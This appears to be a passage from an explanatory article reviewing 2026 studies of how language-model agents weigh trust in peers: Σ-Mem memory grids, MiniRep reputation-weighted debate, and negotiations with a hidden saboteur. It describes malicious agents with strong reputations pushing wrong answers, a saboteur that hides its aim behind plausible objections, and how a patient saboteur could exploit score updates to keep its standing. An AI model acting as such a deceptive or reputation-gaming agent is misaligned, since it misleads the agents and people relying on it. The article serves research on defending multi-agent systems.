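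The last column of the table shows how the models did when the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and a peer with a bad record gave the right one. Every model except GPT-5-mini did worse than it would have done alone. The most extreme case was GPQA without the peers' arguments, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.0% alone, 97.5% when the trusted peer stayed reliable, and 35.0% when that peer gave wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues rightly take the drop as proof that the models were using the record, and it also shows how much harm a trusted peer can do in a single round.

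### A score for each kind of question

Five past rounds fit easily into a prompt, but an agent that works with the same partners for months needs something more compact. In the method of Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, a central model chooses among its peers' answers with the help of a grid of numbers, $M_p$, for each peer $p$. When the correct answer to a question becomes known, the program updates the grid:

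$$M_p \leftarrow \gamma M_p+\eta\,c\,\phi\phi^{T}$$

Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers, scaled to length 1, that describes the question, and $c$ is 1 if the peer was right and −1 if it was wrong. The forgetting factor $\gamma$ shrinks old evidence, and $\eta$ sets the size of each update. For a new question $\phi$, the peer's score is $\phi^{T}M_p\,\phi$. Multiplying this out gives

$$s_p=\eta\sum_t \gamma^{\,\text{age}(t)}\,c_t\,(\phi_t\cdot\phi)^2$$

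Each past answer counts for or against the peer, with more weight the more recent it is and the more the old question resembles the new one. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $\eta$ is 1, and a peer solved a maths problem and then failed a factual question. If the new question has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.6 to the second, the score is 0.9 × 0.8² − 0.6², or about 0.22. If the new question had a similarity of 1 to the factual question and 0 to the maths problem, the score would be −1. The score is a sum, not an average, so it also depends on the amount of evidence.

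A second grid records which peers tend to be right together. If two of three peers are right, the program subtracts the average of 1, 1 and −1 from each value, which leaves 2/3, 2/3 and −4/3. It then multiplies these values in pairs and scales the products by a step size. Before scaling, the link between the two correct peers rises by 4/9, and each of their links to the third peer falls by 8/9. The grid helps to distinguish independent support from a shared mistake when two peers agree.

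While the central model judges a peer's answer, the program adds a signal computed from that peer's first grid to the model's internal activity. The program then asks the model whether to trust the answer, compares its probabilities of replying "Yes" and "No", and combines the result with the second grid.

Σ-Mem was tested on 2,685 maths, factual and programming tasks, with three peers of different strengths. In the training data, for instance, Gemma solved 81% of the grade-school maths problems but only 13% of the reading questions, while Phi solved 62% and 84%. To test whether the memory could adapt, the researchers took tasks where the strongest peer was right and another was wrong, and swapped the two answers in a share of them but kept the peers' names. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct.

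| Method | No swaps | 50% swapped | 70% swapped | 90% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 61.0% | 52.9% | 50.5% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B with Σ-Mem | 63.9% | 56.4% | 62.7% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 66.5% | 68.9% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with Σ-Mem | 71.8% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 77.0% |
| Beta formula, one score per peer | 51.4% | 58.2% | 67.3% | 75.2% |

The smallest central model gained the most, 25 points when 90% of the eligible answers were swapped. The beta formula did badly without swaps, because a single score per peer can't show that Gemma is good at maths and Phi at reading. With 90% swapped, one peer became the best overall, and the beta formula, which dates from 2002, did better than Σ-Mem with three of the five central models. At 50%, half the record contradicted the other half, and Σ-Mem made every central model except the smallest worse. Feng and colleagues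 fairly describe the memory as an accurate record of an ambiguous history, but an agent that can't tell when its history is ambiguous will still follow it.

On 17,403 questions of other kinds, picking the peer with the highest score was right about 60.7% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a majority vote and about 60.9% for a vote weighted by the scores. Most of the gain from picking by score came from one set of reasoning puzzles, BIG-Bench Hard, where Gemma got 28.7% right and the other two peers got less than 13%. Picking by score got about 28.5% right there, close to what always choosing Gemma would give. On the other five sets, it did slightly worse than the majority vote when the central model was one of the two smallest.

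### Reputation in a debate

Σ-Mem is given the right answer after each question. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers the more common case where the right answer is not revealed. It studies multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer a question, may revise their answers after seeing each other's, and combine them into one. Some of the agents may be malicious.

In their example, ten agents look for the centre of the circle $x^2-6x+y^2+2y=9$, which is (3, −1). Seven answer correctly, but three malicious agents with excellent reputations say (3, 1). If each malicious agent's answer has a weight of 3 and each correct agent's answer has a weight of 1, the wrong answer wins by 9 to 7.

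MiniRep prevents this by rating the current answers before it counts the votes. One rating, $p^{\text{pub}}$, measures how well an answer agrees with the others. Another, $p^{\text{sem}}$, comes from a small language model trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. The program combines them as

$$s = p^{\text{pub}}+\omega\,(p^{\text{sem}}-p^{\text{pub}}),\qquad q=s\,(0.75+0.25f)$$

where $\omega$ sets how much weight the small model gets and $f$ measures whether the answer is in the required format. With $\omega$ at 0.5, an answer that scores 0.7 for agreement and 0.4 from the small model gets $s=0.55$. A separate detector looks for suspicious behavior, such as a false claim that everyone agrees.

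After the final answer, the program uses $q$ to update each agent's long-term average and a faster-moving recent average. The long-term average starts with a prior worth about twelve tasks. If an agent gives a suspicious answer, the program restricts it for three tasks. These records, adjusted for the quality and risk of the agent's next answer, determine its weight in the next decision. MiniRep also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model, so ten copies of one model don't count as ten independent sources.

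The tests used 100 tasks from each of three sets: competition maths (MATH), programming (HumanEval Pro) and labelling emotions in short texts (GoEmotions). Ten agents answered the tasks, and MiniRep used seven of the ten answers. In the attacked runs, three of the agents were malicious. The baselines were three simple voting schemes and four reputation systems, including the beta formula and EigenTrust. The table compares MiniRep with the best baseline in each case.

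| Test | Best baseline, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best baseline, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, accuracy | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| HumanEval Pro, accuracy | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |
| GoEmotions, accuracy | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| GoEmotions, F1 | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |

MiniRep shows a clear gain only in maths, where it leads by about 7.5 points with or without attackers. This suggests that much of the gain comes from picking better answers generally, not from resisting attackers. The reputation baselines learned from the same quality estimates after each task, but only MiniRep used them to check the current answers before voting, so the comparison can't separate the value of reputation from the value of checking the current answers. The researchers also trained the small model and the detector on five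 of the seven kinds of attack in the test, though on different tasks. Although the system is for debates, the main test had no debate rounds, and all the methods combined the same stored answers.

### Agents that spot the saboteur and still can't agree

Unlike peers in a debate, who only supply answers, partners in a negotiation have their own interests. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate over projects such as a delivery service. A deal settled five issues, such as budget and location, with four options each. Each agent had private scores for the options and a minimum total it would accept. A deal needed votes from four of the five agents within 15 rounds.

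One agent, the saboteur, secretly wanted no deal and had to hide this by raising plausible objections. The other four were honest, but one or two were hard bargainers who held out for more than their minimum. Every game had at least seven deals that all the honest agents could accept and could pass without the saboteur.

The same five agents played 20 games in a row, with ten runs per condition. Agents carried only their trust scores for one another from game to game, and each score started at 0.5. Depending on the method, they counted each other's good and bad acts for the beta formula, rated conduct on a fixed rubric, or rated it by criteria they chose themselves. With the last two methods, the new score was 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the latest rating.

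The agents were good at finding the saboteur. With two hard bargainers present, they gave it a lower score than every honest party in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. The beta formula stayed above 89% in every condition, while results for the other two methods varied with the model. With the rubric, Gemini 2.5 Flash often gave low scores to honest hard bargainers, whose refusals look like sabotage.

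But the scores alone didn't produce significantly more deals in any condition. Agents reached more deals when the researchers also told them what the scores meant and how to use them in proposals and votes. To test whether this advice improved the scores or only how agents used them, the researchers gave advised agents the scores that agents had formed without advice. The table shows the share of games that ended in a deal, for Grok 4.1 Fast with one hard bargainer.

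| How agents formed the scores | Scores only | The same scores, with advice | Advice from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta formula | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Without any trust scores, 45.5% of games ended in a deal. Sarker and colleagues call the lost deals the trust–agreement gap. If $\alpha(I)$ is the chance of a deal when agents have a given set of trust scores and an instruction $I$ for using them, the gap is

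$$\Delta=\sup_{I'}\alpha(I')-\alpha(I)$$

This gap is the difference between the best result any instruction could achieve with those scores and the current instruction's result. Nobody can try every instruction, but any instruction that beats the current one gives a minimum for the gap. For the beta formula, that minimum is 66.0 − 35.5 = 30.5 points, so better use of the same scores would have saved at least 47% of the failed games.

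To check whether the advice worked by making agents more willing to settle with anyone, the researchers gave agents the advice with every score fixed at 0.5 and, in another test, with random scores. The deal rate rose from 45.5% to 49.0% with fixed scores and to 55.5% with random scores, but neither increase was statistically significant. Informative scores did better than both, though given the 55.5% result, the advice alone may have had some effect.

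Most of the failures were near misses. A deal can survive one rejection, but the saboteur nearly always votes no, so a single hard bargainer who also votes no will block the deal. In the setting with two hard bargainers, this happened in around 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48% of Grok's. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it realized in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was therefore decisive. One agent rejected a deal worth 77 points from a party it trusted, hoping for one worth 92.

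The benefit also depended on the model. Gemini identified the saboteur at least as well as Grok with two of the three methods, but advice changed its rate of deals by no more than four points. When Gemini cast the deciding vote against a deal, it ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74–94% of cases, compared with 10–16% for Grok.

### Tasks without an answer key

These experiments have true labels for who is reliable, which most studies of trust lack. Zhou and colleagues chose which peer would be reliable, Feng and colleagues checked every answer against a key, and Sarker and colleagues assigned the role of saboteur. Gemini 3 Flash's 100% score therefore means that it picked the peer who was actually reliable every time, whereas the scores on the conference phones could not show whether anyone was actually reliable. True labels also let researchers test separately whether a model recognizes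 a reliable partner and whether it benefits from doing so, and the negotiation study found a gap between the two.

Many tasks that people give to agents have no answer key. If an agent commissions a market analysis from another, it may not learn for a year whether the advice was good, if it ever does. Feng and colleagues revealed the correct answers to between 5% and 100% of the questions and found that Σ-Mem did worse with less feedback. MiniRep doesn't need an answer key, but it partly treats agreement as a sign of quality, so a mistake that most agents share will raise the reputation of those who make it. Its clearest gains were in maths, where answers are right or wrong. On emotion labelling, the most subjective of its three tests, an ordinary majority vote had a higher F1 score when there was no attack.

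An agent's record may also describe a model that no longer runs it, since a provider can replace the model and keep the agent's name. Forgetting helps, but at a cost that Feng and colleagues calculate. For a peer with steady competence $\mu$ on one kind of question, the ratio of signal to noise in its score is

$$\mu\sqrt{\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}}$$

This is 4.4$\mu$ with a forgetting factor of 0.9 and 14.1$\mu$ with 0.99. But if a peer with a long perfect record starts to fail every time, its score turns negative after seven wrong answers with a factor of 0.9 and after 69 with 0.99. MiniRep's cap on copies works only if the system knows which model each agent runs on. That is a reasonable assumption inside one company, but much less so in a public registry.

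Strategic partners are the hardest case. In the main adversarial test by Zhou and colleagues, the unreliable peers were wrong every time, so they never built a record of correct answers. A strategic peer would behave more like the peer that turned unreliable, answering correctly until it had a reason not to. Zhou and colleagues tried having the agent work out its own answer first and consider it alongside the others. When all the peers were wrong on GPQA and showed only their answers, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35.0% to 55.0%, still far below the 90.0% it scored alone.

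MiniRep was tested against agents that built up a reputation before attacking. It beat the best baseline by one to three points in five of eight such tests on programming tasks, and tied in two. But its detector had been trained on attacks of this kind.

The saboteur in the negotiations had a single fixed aim and no allies, and the honest agents still found it harder to detect when it was run by Grok than when it was run by Gemini. It could also have built up a good reputation before acting. Under the rule that keeps 0.7 of the old score, a party that earns the top rating in five games rises from 0.5 to 0.92. If it then sabotages the sixth game and gets the lowest rating, its score is still 0.64, above the 0.5 that a stranger starts with. Its score falls below 0.5 only after it sabotages a second game, so a patient saboteur could pick the game with the most at stake and keep most of its reputation.
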